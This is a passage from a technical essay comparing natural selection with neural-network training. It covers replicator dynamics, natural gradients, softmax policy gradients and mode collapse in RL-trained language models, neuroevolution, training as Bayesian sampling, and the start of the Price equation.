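while keeping $\sum_i v_i = 0$, since the shares must still add up to one. The solution has the form $v_i = x_i(f_i - \lambda)$ for some number $\lambda$, and the changes sum to zero only if $\lambda$ equals the mean fitness $\bar f$. Hence $v_i = x_i(f_i - \bar f)$, which is the replicator equation.

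The law depends on the metric. With ordinary distance, $v_i$ would be $f_i$ minus the unweighted average of the fitnesses, so a type with a 1% share would change by as much per unit of time as an equally fit type with a 50% share. *Escort Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) studies the family of laws obtained by replacing $x_i$ in the metric with another positive function of $x_i$.

### Bayes' rule as a step of size one

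A mixture model averages the predictions of several hypotheses, using mixture weights $\pi_i$ that sum to one. If hypothesis $i$ gives the observation $E$ probability $p_i$, the mixture gives it $P(E) = \sum_i \pi_i p_i$. Now let the learner climb the log evidence, $\ln P(E)$. Its slope in the direction of $\pi_i$ is $p_i/P(E)$, which plays the part of fitness, and the average of these slopes is one. The natural gradient is therefore

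$$\pi_i\left(\frac{p_i}{P(E)} - 1\right) = r_i - \pi_i ,$$

where $r_i = \pi_i p_i / P(E)$ is the posterior probability. A step of size one adds $r_i - \pi_i$ to $\pi_i$ and lands exactly on $r_i$, so the step is Bayes' rule.

For the three coins, a step of size one half after one head moves the probabilities halfway from the equal priors to the posteriors of 0.1875, 0.3125 and 0.5, giving 0.260, 0.323 and 0.417. The tempered posterior with $\eta = 1/2$ is close but not identical, at 0.255, 0.329 and 0.416.

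The proof requires the step to change the shares themselves. If a full step on the log evidence changed the logarithms of the shares instead, it would overshoot to shares of about 0.20, 0.29 and 0.51. In logarithmic coordinates, Bayes' rule is instead a full step on the average log-likelihood $\sum_i \pi_i \ln p_i$, which adds $\ln p_i$ to the logarithm of each prior. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) uses this additive form to describe Bayes' rule as a sum of natural gradients.

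*Homeomorphic-Invariance of EM* (2020) shows that, for a broad class of models, each round of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting mixture models, is mirror descent with step size one. EM updates the mixture weights by averaging the posterior probabilities across the data. These posteriors are usually called "responsibilities", as in *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025). With a single observation, the update is again Bayes' rule. With a head and a tail, one round of EM moves equal weights to 0.344, 0.335 and 0.321, while Bayes' rule gives 0.339, 0.403 and 0.258. The results differ because EM assumes a freshly drawn coin for each toss, while the Bayesian calculation assumes the same coin throughout.

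### When there is nothing to climb

If fitness depends on the shares, selection may not be steepest ascent on any function. A potential is a function $V(x)$ whose partial derivative with respect to each $x_i$ is that type's fitness. *Natural Gradient Ascent in Evolutionary Games* (2022) restates the known theorem that when a potential exists, the replicator equation follows its natural gradient. The derivation is the same as before, with $V$ in place of mean fitness.

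Suppose individuals meet at random, and type $i$ earns $a_{ij}$ on meeting type $j$, so that $f_i = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j$. If the payoffs are symmetric, meaning that $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$ for every pair, then half the mean fitness is a potential. Adding the same number to every type's payoff against a given opponent doesn't affect the replicator equation, so a potential also exists if such additions can make the payoffs symmetric.

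A potential can rise while the population becomes worse off. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while defecting earns 5 and 1. Subtracting 5 from both payoffs against cooperators makes the payoff matrix symmetric, with potential $-x_C^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_D^2$. As defectors take over, the potential rises from −1 to 0.5, while mean fitness in the original payoffs falls from 3 to 1.

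Rock-paper-scissors has no potential. If each type earns 1 against the type it beats, −1 against the type that beats it, and 0 against itself, every gain is matched by an equal loss and the mean fitness is always zero. The three fitnesses also sum to zero, so the rates of change of the logarithms of the three shares cancel out and the product of the shares stays constant. If rock, paper and scissors start with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the product remains 0.03 while paper spreads at the expense of rock, then scissors at the expense of paper, then rock at the expense of scissors, until the population returns to its starting point. A potential would have to rise all the way round this loop, which is impossible because it must have the same value whenever the shares are the same.

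With the finite steps of multiplicative weights, the average of the growth factors $e^{\eta f_i}$ exceeds one in this game, so the product of the shares shrinks every round. The population spirals outwards until one type after another comes close to extinction.

The same problem arises when there are two learners. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* shows that under the replicator equation each player follows the steepest ascent of their own payoff, but every move by one player changes the slope of the other's payoff. Lascu and colleagues note that in games with directly opposed interests, the shared objective no longer falls steadily. They add a penalty for deviating from a reference strategy and show that, under certain conditions, the players approach equilibrium exponentially fast.

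### How fast mean fitness rises

The rate at which mean fitness changes has two parts, one from changing shares and one from changing fitnesses:

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = \sum_i f_i \frac{dx_i}{dt} + \sum_i x_i \frac{df_i}{dt}.$$

Substituting the replicator equation into the first sum gives $\sum_i x_i f_i(f_i - \bar f)$, which is the variance in fitness (the mean of the squared fitnesses minus the square of the mean). If the fitnesses are constant, the second sum is zero and mean fitness rises at a rate equal to this variance.

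This is the simplest form of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection" that the biologist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Selection is fast when fitness varies widely and stops when all the types present are equally fit. The variance in fitness is also the squared speed of the population in the Fisher-Rao metric. In discrete generations, mean fitness rises by the variance divided by the mean. For the bacteria that doubled and tripled, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, this is 0.24/2.4 = 0.1, which matches the rise from 2.4 to 2.5.

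The result fails when the second sum isn't zero. At the starting point in rock-paper-scissors, the variance is 0.04, but the fitnesses fall by 0.04 on average as the successful types become more common, so mean fitness doesn't change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the second sum is negative and larger in magnitude than the variance, so mean fitness falls. With symmetric payoffs, the second sum equals the variance, so mean fitness rises at twice the rate the theorem gives. A deteriorating environment can also lower every type's fitness while selection continues, and harmful mutations reduce mean fitness further.

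Harper calls Fisher's theorem one of several "mathematical and statistical facts that happen to model evolutionary processes". The theorem also holds for savings accounts with fixed interest rates.

### Plain gradients on softmax scores

Networks seldom store shares directly. A network usually computes a score $s_i$ for each option, which can be any number, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, $\pi_i = e^{s_i}/\sum_k e^{s_k}$. Plain gradient ascent on the scores follows a different law from selection, even though adding to a score multiplies that option's unscaled weight $e^{s_i}$.

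The slope of the log evidence with respect to $s_i$ is $r_i - \pi_i$. The natural gradient has the same expression, but here it gives the change in the score rather than the share. For the three coins, a full step on the scores after one head moves the shares only to 0.286, 0.324 and 0.391.

For options with fixed fitness, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, derive the plain gradient as

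$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

whereas the replicator equation requires each score to grow at the rate $f_i$ itself. The extra factor $\pi_i$ slows down rare options. Converting from scores to shares gives what Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, call a cubic dynamic:

$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt} = \pi_i\Big[\pi_i(f_i - \bar f) - \sum_k \pi_k^2 (f_k - \bar f)\Big].$$

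The two laws can even move a share in opposite directions, as they do for option A here:

| Option | Share | Fitness | Rate of change, replicator | Rate of change, softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 3 | +0.078 | −0.001 |
| B | 0.65 | 2 | +0.358 | +0.164 |
| C | 0.30 | 0 | −0.435 | −0.162 |

A is the fittest option, but under the softmax gradient it loses share at first, because B's score rises faster. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the best options eventually win, but in this example A takes more than ten times as long to overtake B as under the replicator equation with the same learning rate.

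Inferior options also persist longer under the softmax gradient than under the replicator equation. Suppose two options have fitnesses of 1 and 0 and start with equal shares. The worse one falls to 1% after 4.6 units of time under the replicator equation and after 54 under the softmax gradient. It falls to 0.1% after 6.9 and about 506 units, respectively. Under the softmax gradient, the losing share shrinks only in proportion to $1/t$, although Ahmadi and colleagues write that concentration is exponential under both laws.

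Replicator dynamics and plain gradient ascent both increase mean fitness. Plain gradient ascent takes the steepest route when distance is measured as Euclidean distance between scores. In the table's example, it raises mean fitness at 0.32 per unit of time, compared with 0.95 under replicator dynamics.

### Actions that compete

In reinforcement learning, an agent's policy gives each available action a probability. These probabilities are shares, and an action's expected reward is its fitness.

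The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin connected this with the replicator equation in 1997, using a simple model of habit. After taking an action and receiving a reward $u$ between 0 and 1, the agent moves that action's probability a fraction $\varepsilon u$ of the way towards one and shrinks the others in proportion. The probability of action $i$ rises by $\varepsilon u_i(1 - \pi_i)$ when the agent takes it, and falls by $\varepsilon u_k \pi_i$ when the agent takes action $k$ instead. Weighting each case by its probability gives an expected change of

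$$\varepsilon\,\pi_i\,(u_i - \bar u),$$

which is the replicator equation. A single agent's path is random, and after any one trial the agent favours the action it has just taken, even if the reward was poor. But when the steps are very small, the path over any fixed stretch of time stays close to the replicator equation.

Modern agents mostly use softmax policy gradients, whose average update has the extra factor $\pi_i$. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show how this factor slows adaptation in a coin-matching game. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so always playing tails is the best fixed choice. By the switch, the policy-gradient learner almost never plays tails, and its score for tails recovers slowly because the probability is so small. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of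 rounds. Adding a third action that always forfeits makes its regret grow linearly, while the regret of Hedge stays constant.

Their remedy, NeuRD, changes one line of the algorithm so that the update to each action's score uses the action's advantage (its payoff minus the average) without the factor $\pi_i$. When there is only one situation and the agent sees every action's payoff, NeuRD is the same as Hedge. It adapted faster than policy gradients in simplified poker games. When a neural network computes the scores, NeuRD matches the replicator equation less closely, because adjusting a weight to raise one score also changes others.

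The extra factor $\pi_i$ makes the policy gradient's updates much less noisy than NeuRD's. An agent normally sees the reward only for the action it took, and has to divide that reward by the action's probability to get an unbiased estimate. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) points out that $\pi_i$ cancels this division in the policy gradient but not in NeuRD. If the agent takes an action that has a 1% probability, NeuRD multiplies the reward by 100.

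### Answers that compete

Developers now use similar methods to train language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, an automatic checker scores them, and training raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind. They group answers into "modes", or recurring ways of solving a problem, and compare training with natural selection among the modes. But their equation for GRPO applies the softmax factor twice, so it follows the softmax law rather than the plain replicator equation.

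Some predictions hold under either law. Correct modes should gain share if a faulty checker passes correct answers more often than wrong ones, and lose share if it passes them less often. Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model to write Python code and found that its accuracy rose or fell as predicted when they varied the checker's errors.

Two modes with the same reward keep the same probability ratio under the replicator equation, but under the softmax gradient the ratio grows in favor of the more common one, as Barzdukas and colleagues prove. They leave open whether the more common mode eventually takes all the probability, but their equations imply that it does. The logarithm of the ratio between two of the best modes, $i$ and $j$, grows at the rate $(\pi_i - \pi_j)(r^* - \bar R)$, where $r^* - \bar R$ is the gap between the best reward and the average. This gap shrinks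 no faster than in proportion to $1/t$, whose integral over time is infinite, so a single mode ends up with all the probability unless several of the best modes start with exactly equal probability. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO.

Real models do produce few distinct solutions. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) reports that every leading model tested used fewer than 1.5 "effective" solutions, on problems with up to 355. This fits the softmax law but doesn't show that the law is the cause. Training samples a few answers per problem, and Rad and colleagues compare the resulting randomness to genetic drift, which can also eliminate equally good types.

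The effect of a Kullback-Leibler penalty on these dynamics depends on which policy it measures distance from. Rad and colleagues show that penalising distance from the current policy at each step restores multiplicative weights and, for small steps, the replicator equation. Developers often penalise distance from the model as it was before training instead. An answer's fitness then becomes its reward minus $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so an answer becomes less fit as it grows more common. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives replicator-like equations from the natural gradient of this penalised objective. The shares settle in proportion to $\pi_{\text{start}}\,e^{\text{reward}/\beta}$, so answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio.

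*Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the replicator equation to next-token prediction in language models and shows that the flow converges to the softmax probabilities. But a model computes its softmax in a single step, so the flow doesn't correspond to a process inside the network.

Barzdukas and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the competitors look more like inner parts of a model. They trained a small language model to answer quiz questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero when the same questions were labelled B.

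Selection among policies describes this result well. Alice and Bob are ways of answering, which the researchers told apart by the name in the output, and a single set of weights produced both. The experiment doesn't show that one group of weights implemented Alice and another Bob, or that two such groups competed. In the other work on reinforcement learning, too, the types are actions or answers, and their shares are the probabilities of producing them.

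### Selection within a limited family

A language model has far too many possible answers to store a separate probability for each. Instead, it computes all the probabilities from the same weights, which can't produce every possible distribution. The replicator equation may therefore lead to a distribution that no setting of the weights can produce.

Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022), in *Conjugate Natural Selection*, consider a distribution $\rho(h;\theta)$ over hypotheses $h$, with parameters $\theta$, where each hypothesis's fitness is the negative of its loss. They prove that, of all small changes in $\theta$, one along the natural gradient follows the replicator equation most closely. To measure the error, they take the difference between the actual growth rate of the logarithm of each hypothesis's share and the rate given by the replicator equation, then average the squared differences,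 weighted by the shares. They also extend the result to continuous-time Bayesian inference. *The Bayesian Learning Rule* (2021) had already linked natural gradients to the best Bayesian approximation for a narrower class of distributions.

The best available fit can still be poor. Suppose each type consists of two switches, and the family sets the probability of each switch being on independently. A type has fitness 1 if its switches match and 0 otherwise. When both probabilities are one half, the four types have equal shares and the variance in fitness is 0.25. The replicator equation would increase the shares of the two matching types, and mean fitness would start to rise at 0.25 per unit of time. But the family can't represent a correlation between the switches. Raising either probability alone increases the share of one matching type and reduces the other's by the same amount, so the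 natural gradient is zero and the probabilities don't change.

In general, the natural gradient amounts to a regression that predicts each hypothesis's fitness from the directions in which the family can move. Mean fitness then rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness that the regression explains.

Raab and colleagues also identify which averages still change at the correct rate. For a bell curve with adjustable mean and spread, these include the mean and the variance. Under the replicator equation the curve might split into two peaks, but the family allows only one. Even the rates for the mean and variance are correct only from moment to moment, because they depend on the current curve, whose shape soon differs from that of the population it approximates.

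Unlike the exact equation, the approximation isn't confined to hypotheses present at the start, because it uses bell curves, which always give every hypothesis some probability. Raab and colleagues used two-dimensional bell curves to search a surface with many local dips. At each step, they drew 40 sample points and updated the five numbers that describe the curve, without having to breed a population of candidate solutions.

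The theorem applies to the natural gradient, which is rarely practical for large networks because it requires a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. For a network with a billion weights, that matrix has $10^{18}$ entries. Plain gradient descent has no such guarantee of a best fit, even in the simple softmax case.

How the replicator equation applies to a neural network also depends on what counts as a hypothesis. Raab and colleagues mention that each hypothesis could be a complete setting of the network's weights. Ordinary training keeps only one setting at a time, so that setting's share of the population is always one, and the replicator equation leaves the share unchanged. If the hypotheses are instead a language model's possible answers, a single network defines a distribution over them. Its weights are then the parameters $\theta$ that describe the population of answers,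 not members of it.

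## Limits in which evolution and network training coincide

Ordinary training involves only one network, but several researchers have matched it with evolution by taking a limit in which mutations shrink towards zero, populations grow without bound, or training continues forever. No real network reaches these limits, so the match is approximate. In most cases, selection acts on complete networks.

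### Mutating a whole network

Neuroevolution trains a network by changing its weights at random and favouring changes that help, without calculating gradients. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021) analyse the simplest version in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. It uses a single network with weights $\theta$ and loss $L$. Each step creates a mutant by adding an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight. The mutant replaces the original if its loss is no higher. If its loss is higher by $\Delta L$, it replaces the original with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta L}$, where a larger $\beta$ makes replacement less likely.

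Every mutation is as likely as its mirror image. For small mutations, if one of the pair lowers the loss, the other raises it by about the same amount. The program always accepts the first and sometimes rejects the second, so the weights drift downhill. The chance of rejection is roughly $\beta \Delta L$, which is proportional to the slope, and averaging over all mutations gives

$$\text{average step} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

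This is gradient descent with learning rate $\beta\sigma^2/2$. A single run also has random noise of about $\sigma$ per step in each weight.

In the earlier example, a single weight starts at 1 and has loss $(\theta-3)^2$. With $\beta = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.001$, the average step is 0.00002, 50 times smaller than a typical mutation. But the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only in proportion to the square root of that number. After 2,500 steps both are about 0.05. From then on the drift dominates until the weight nears 3, where it fluctuates with a typical error of 0.22.

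Smaller mutations don't make such a run any smoother. Halving $\sigma$ quadruples the number of steps needed to cover the same distance and leaves the same scatter at the end. Smaller mutations do bring each run closer to the path of steepest descent if $\beta$ is infinite, so that the program accepts only mutations that don't raise the loss. The weights then drift downhill by about $0.4\sigma$ per step, however steep the slope is.

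Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict version on a network with 30 hidden neurons and 90 weights, trained to reproduce a sine wave. They took ten mutation steps for every gradient step. Single runs fluctuated around the gradient descent path, and the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, with some discrepancy in the largest weights. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, single runs did not look much like gradient descent, but their average still roughly followed it.

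The average network across runs can mislead, because it follows the gradient averaged over all the runs' positions. That equals the gradient at the average position only if the runs stay close together or the loss is quadratic. Suppose the loss has two equally deep valleys and every run starts on the ridge between them. Half the runs end up in each valley, but the average network remains on the ridge, where the loss is high and no run stays.

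The program accepts or rejects all the changes together, so it will keep a harmful change to one weight if changes elsewhere make up for it. Whitelam and colleagues point out that the result does not need a population, since the program compares each mutant only with its own parent.

### How much the result depends on evolution

Other acceptance rules lead to the same direction of travel. Imagine a parent that splits into an exact copy and a mutant, one of which becomes the next parent. Fitness is the chance of becoming that parent. For the mutant, this chance $p(\Delta f)$ rises smoothly with its advantage $\Delta f$ on some fixed score $f$. For a tiny mutation $m$, the advantage is $m \cdot \nabla f$, so the chance is close to $p(0) + p'(0)\, m \cdot \nabla f$. If mutations are equally likely in all directions, the constant term averages out and the expected change is

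$$p'(0)\, s^2\, \nabla f,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the mutations in each direction. The lineage climbs the score by the steepest route, on average.

This derivation assumes a fixed scoring rule, a genome that is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers, tiny and symmetric mutations, and a population of one or two individuals that exchange no genes. Biological evolution meets none of these conditions fully. The population can be larger if each mutation either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears. If mutations favour some directions, the expected step tilts towards them.

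These assumptions make the conclusion almost inevitable. Symmetric mutations have no preferred direction, and the effect of a tiny mutation on the score depends only on the score's slope, so a rule that favours better mutants can only follow that slope. The derivation therefore shows little that is specific to evolution.

The noise in stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of training, also differs from the noise produced by symmetric mutations. It comes from the random choice of examples in each batch. Suppose two weights both have a slope of +1 on one half of the examples and −1 on the other. The true slopes are zero, but a batch of one example always moves both weights in the same direction, whereas symmetric mutations would move them independently.

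Letting the score vary between generations, as the examples vary between batches, removes part of this difference. Each generation's expected step then follows that generation's slopes, and the two weights tend to move together. Mutation still adds its own noise. These differences hardly affect the claim that both processes tend to improve the score, but they matter a great deal for predicting which of many good solutions a training run will find, because that can depend on the noise and the step size.

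### A training run as a lineage

In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) objects that the acceptance formula used by Whitelam and colleagues comes from physics and is of no use to biologists. Grimmer instead derives gradient steps from reproduction, starting with a large population of asexual organisms. Each has a genotype $\theta$, again a list of continuous numbers, and a fitness $F(\theta)$ that combines its survival and its number of offspring. Selection follows the replicator equation, and mutation then adds a small amount, $\mu^2$, to the variance of the genotypes.

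Consider a group whose genotypes form a narrow bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Over such a short range, $\ln F$ is close to a straight line with some slope $g$. Multiplying a bell curve by $e^{g\theta}$ leaves its width unchanged and shifts its mean by $\sigma^2 g$. After selection and mutation, the group therefore has

$$\text{mean } m + \sigma^2\, \nabla \ln F(m), \qquad \text{variance } \sigma^2 + \mu^2.$$

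If fitness is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the loss, selection moves the population's mean trait by gradient descent, with a learning rate equal to the trait's variance, $\sigma^2$. If all the organisms are identical, the variance is zero and selection can't change the mean.

The formula agrees with exact selection in the limit of small variance. With the loss $(\theta-3)^2$, a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula moves the mean to 1.04 and exact selection moves it to 1.039. With a standard deviation of 1, the formula moves the mean to 5, past the minimum at 3, while exact selection moves it to 2.33.

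Mutation widens the group in every generation, so the approximation eventually fails. Grimmer restores it by following a randomly chosen narrower subgroup, whose mean differs by chance from the whole group's. This difference adds noise to the step, and the noise represents genetic drift. The noise must have variance $\mu^2$ to keep the variance constant. Because the organisms don't interbreed and their fitness doesn't depend on the shares, one can divide the population into any subgroups, follow each separately, and reassemble the exact population by weighting every lineage by its accumulated fitness.

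Grimmer calls this procedure a Darwinian Lineage Simulation and shows that stochastic gradient descent fits it once the right noise is added. So do many versions of natural gradient descent and of Newton's method, which adjusts its steps to the curvature of the loss. Adam fits only after a change to its momentum term, which carries part of earlier steps into the next one.

On this reading, a training run represents one lineage. Lineages compete, and their relative sizes follow the replicator equation, with each lineage's mean fitness as its fitness. But a single run tracks only its lineage's position, not its size. Within the lineage, selection acts on a cloud of slightly different genotypes, and the run stores only the centre of that cloud. An ordinary network has no such cloud, and an engineer chooses its learning rate.

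The genotype can encode a network's starting weights and learning rule instead of its trained weights. Grimmer takes this approach in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, where a complete training run is one lifetime and every failure at a task carries a small risk of death. If the risk is 1%, each failure multiplies average fitness by 0.99, so the logarithm of fitness falls in proportion to the number of failures, and evolution favours fast learners. Evolution then performs gradient ascent from one lifetime to the next, while ordinary training takes place within each lifetime.

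In population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, selection is literal, and the individuals that reproduce are again complete networks. Many networks train side by side, and the program occasionally replaces one with a copy of another. Networks that score well are more likely to be copied. The copy inherits the weights, while settings such as the learning rate mutate. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) shows that the shares of the different settings follow a selection-mutation equation in the limit of infinitely many networks and training that settles much faster than selection acts. The fitness of a setting is an average over the weights that training tends to reach with it.

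### Training as Bayesian sampling

The mutation rule of Whitelam and colleagues also has a long-run distribution that holds for mutations of any size. If a run with finite $\beta$ goes on for long enough, the probability of finding it at weights $\theta$ becomes proportional to $e^{-\beta L(\theta)}$. If $\beta = 1$ and $L$ is the total log loss on the data minus the logarithm of a prior, the run visits each weight vector in proportion to its Bayesian posterior probability. A population of weight vectors under selection would have these same probabilities as its shares, so a very long run of one network can substitute for a population.

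Gradient descent with added noise can do the same. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes a case in which the match is exact. The gradient is computed on all the data, weight decay acts as the prior, and every weight receives independent noise of the same size. The step size must go to zero and the training time to infinity. Physicists call the resulting process Langevin dynamics.

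In real training, the noise comes from the random choice of batches. Stephan Mandt and colleagues argued in 2017 that this noise can be enough to make training sample approximately from a posterior. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), which builds on their work, lists the conditions: small steps, batches much smaller than the data set, and noise that changes slowly as the weights move. The posterior is then tempered, to a degree set by the learning rate and batch size.

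Chris Mingard and colleagues studied a related question in 2021, in which the types are functions. A function here is a network's full mapping from inputs to outputs, and many weight vectors can produce the same one. Scherlis and Belrose (2025) recount in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* that Mingard's group found evidence that training selects functions roughly as Bayesian updating would, with the functions of randomly initialised networks as the prior. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) caution in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide layers.

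### Where the noise differs

A network with one weight $\theta$ shows the problem with batch noise. Suppose its log losses on two training examples are $(\theta-2)^2$ and $(\theta-4)^2$. With a flat prior, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 0.25. Stochastic gradient descent on one random example at a time also fluctuates around 3, but with variance $\eta/(1-\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This variance is 0.11 at $\eta=0.1$ and matches the posterior only at $\eta=0.2$.

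If both errors are instead $(\theta-3)^2$, the posterior stays the same, but stochastic gradient descent settles on exactly 3 because both examples now give the same gradient and so produce no noise. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that training on clean labels similarly ends at a single value in networks whose layers only multiply and add. With noisy labels, the weights spread out roughly as in Langevin dynamics for a while, though they may still collapse to a single value in the long run.

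In larger networks, batch noise is stronger in some directions than in others, and it changes as the weights move. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) lists this and finite step size as the two main differences between Langevin dynamics and real training. Uneven noise can also keep the weights from reaching an equilibrium in which moves between any two regions are equally frequent in both directions. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the weights can keep circulating after the loss levels off, somewhat as strategy shares do in rock-paper-scissors. A posterior can't describe this flow because it gives only the probability of each weight vector.

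### How far training can reach

Scherlis and Belrose think real training probably doesn't sample from the posterior, partly because even Langevin dynamics, with ideal noise, would take unrealistically long to do so. They also estimate that a random draw of starting weights has about a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of behaving almost exactly like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model. No physical population of random networks would contain such a model, so selection among the initial networks could never find it.

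*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that the order of the limits can also change the answer. If the noise is removed first and training then runs forever, the weights stay in the first valley they enter, as in gradient flow. If training runs forever first and the noise is then reduced, the weights will have visited every valley in proportion to its posterior probability, as in Bayesian inference.

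Weaker claims may still hold. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the posterior does not describe where the weights end up within a valley of the loss, but may describe which valley they end up in. The probability of training ending in a low-loss region would then be proportional to the prior volume around it. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) compare late training to a fluid seeping through porous rock. In their account, the weights settle locally into a tempered posterior, corrected for which regions they can reach.

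Training and Bayesian sampling can produce networks that perform differently on new data. The simplest exact sampler, Guess and Check, draws weight vectors at random until one fits the training data. This amounts to selection with a fitness of one for networks that fit and zero for all others. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) compared it with gradient descent in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. They prove that as the layers get wider, Guess and Check becomes no better on new data than a random draw that ignores the training data. With more layers, its performance approaches perfection, at least in the linear case with a suitably normalised prior. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments.

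Pakman and colleagues studied image-recognition networks with between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. Waiting for random draws to fit the data would have taken far too long. They instead used a method from physics to estimate, among all the weight vectors that fit, how many reach each level of accuracy on new images. For their basic network and a set of handwritten digits, the results were:

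| Training images | Typical random network that fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also narrowed in most of the other comparisons, though in a deeper network it widened from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 images. With little data, then, gradient descent finds much better solutions than selection among random networks typically would. These networks are very small by current standards, so the result doesn't show how large the gap is in a language model.

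### Genes that share a payoff

Another limit theorem concerns parts, in this case genes. In *Algorithms, Games, and Evolution* (2014), Erick Chastain, Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and Umesh Vazirani showed that weak selection in a sexual population amounts to the multiplicative weights algorithm.

In a simple version, each organism carries one copy of each of two genes, and each gene comes in several variants, or alleles. An organism with allele $i$ of the first gene and allele $j$ of the second has fitness $1 + s\,u_{ij}$, where $s$ is small because selection is weak. Suppose that the alleles combine at random, so that a fraction $x_i y_j$ of the organisms carry both. The carriers of allele $i$ then have an average payoff of $u_i = \sum_j y_j u_{ij}$, and the allele's next share is

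$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{1 + s\,u_i}{1 + s\,\bar u}.$$

This is the linear form of multiplicative weights with learning rate $s$, and the second gene follows the same rule. Sexual reproduction shuffles the alleles into new combinations but leaves the share of each one unchanged. The two genes are players in a game, and they always receive the same payoff, $u_{ij}$, because the alleles in an organism survive or die together.

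Multiplicative weights balances the payoff an option has accumulated against the entropy of the shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread. When $s$ is small, entropy gets a large weight. Chastain and colleagues suggested that this might help explain why sexual populations keep so much genetic variety.

Reshef Meir and David Parkes corrected both the theorem and this conclusion in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*. They showed that the assumption of random combination contradicts the dynamics. Suppose two genes each have two equally common alleles, and matching pairs have a fitness of 1.1 and mismatched pairs 0.9. Each matching pair starts at 25% of the population, and selection raises it to 27.5%. Even if mating shuffles the two genes freely, it brings the figure only halfway back, to 26.25%, so the alleles are no longer combined at random after one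 generation. With fitnesses of 1.01 and 0.99 the figure is 25.125%, so weak selection makes the error small but doesn't remove it.

Averaging each allele's payoff over the partners it actually has makes the update exact for selection of any strength, because shuffling alleles into new combinations doesn't change the share of each allele. However, allele shares alone are then not enough to predict the next generation, since the payoffs depend on how often each combination occurs.

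Meir and Parkes also concluded that the dynamics guarantees nothing about the population beyond what follows from its convergence. In particular, it doesn't preserve diversity. If the two alleles in a matching pair each start at 60% for their gene, and pairs form at random, each allele's share rises to about 61% after one generation, and both rival alleles eventually disappear.

An allele has a share because many organisms carry its rivals at the same time, and it has a fitness of its own because mating tests it in many combinations. A weight in a mutating network has no share or fitness of its own, since the program evaluates its change only once, together with the changes to all the other weights. Bayesian sampling likewise assigns probabilities to complete weight vectors or whole functions. Neither result therefore bears on whether the parts of a network compete. The genetic theorem would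 apply only to a population of networks that swap parts, and each part would still receive the payoff of its whole network.

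## The Price equation and other identities that hold for any change

Some comparisons between training and evolution need no limits, because they rest on equations that hold for any change. The best known is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It splits the change in a trait's population average into a part that comes from changes in the members' shares of the population and a part that comes from changes in the members themselves. It applies to the neurons of a network as readily as to organisms. When it is applied to a training step, some of the effect often counts as selection, though what this means is much less clear.

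### Two ways for an average to change

Let $x_i$ be the share of member $i$ and $z_i$ the value of some trait, such as its height. After the change these become $x_i'$ and $z_i'$, so the average trait changes by $\sum_i x_i' z_i' - \sum_i x_i z_i$. Subtracting and adding $\sum_i x_i' z_i$ gives the Price equation:

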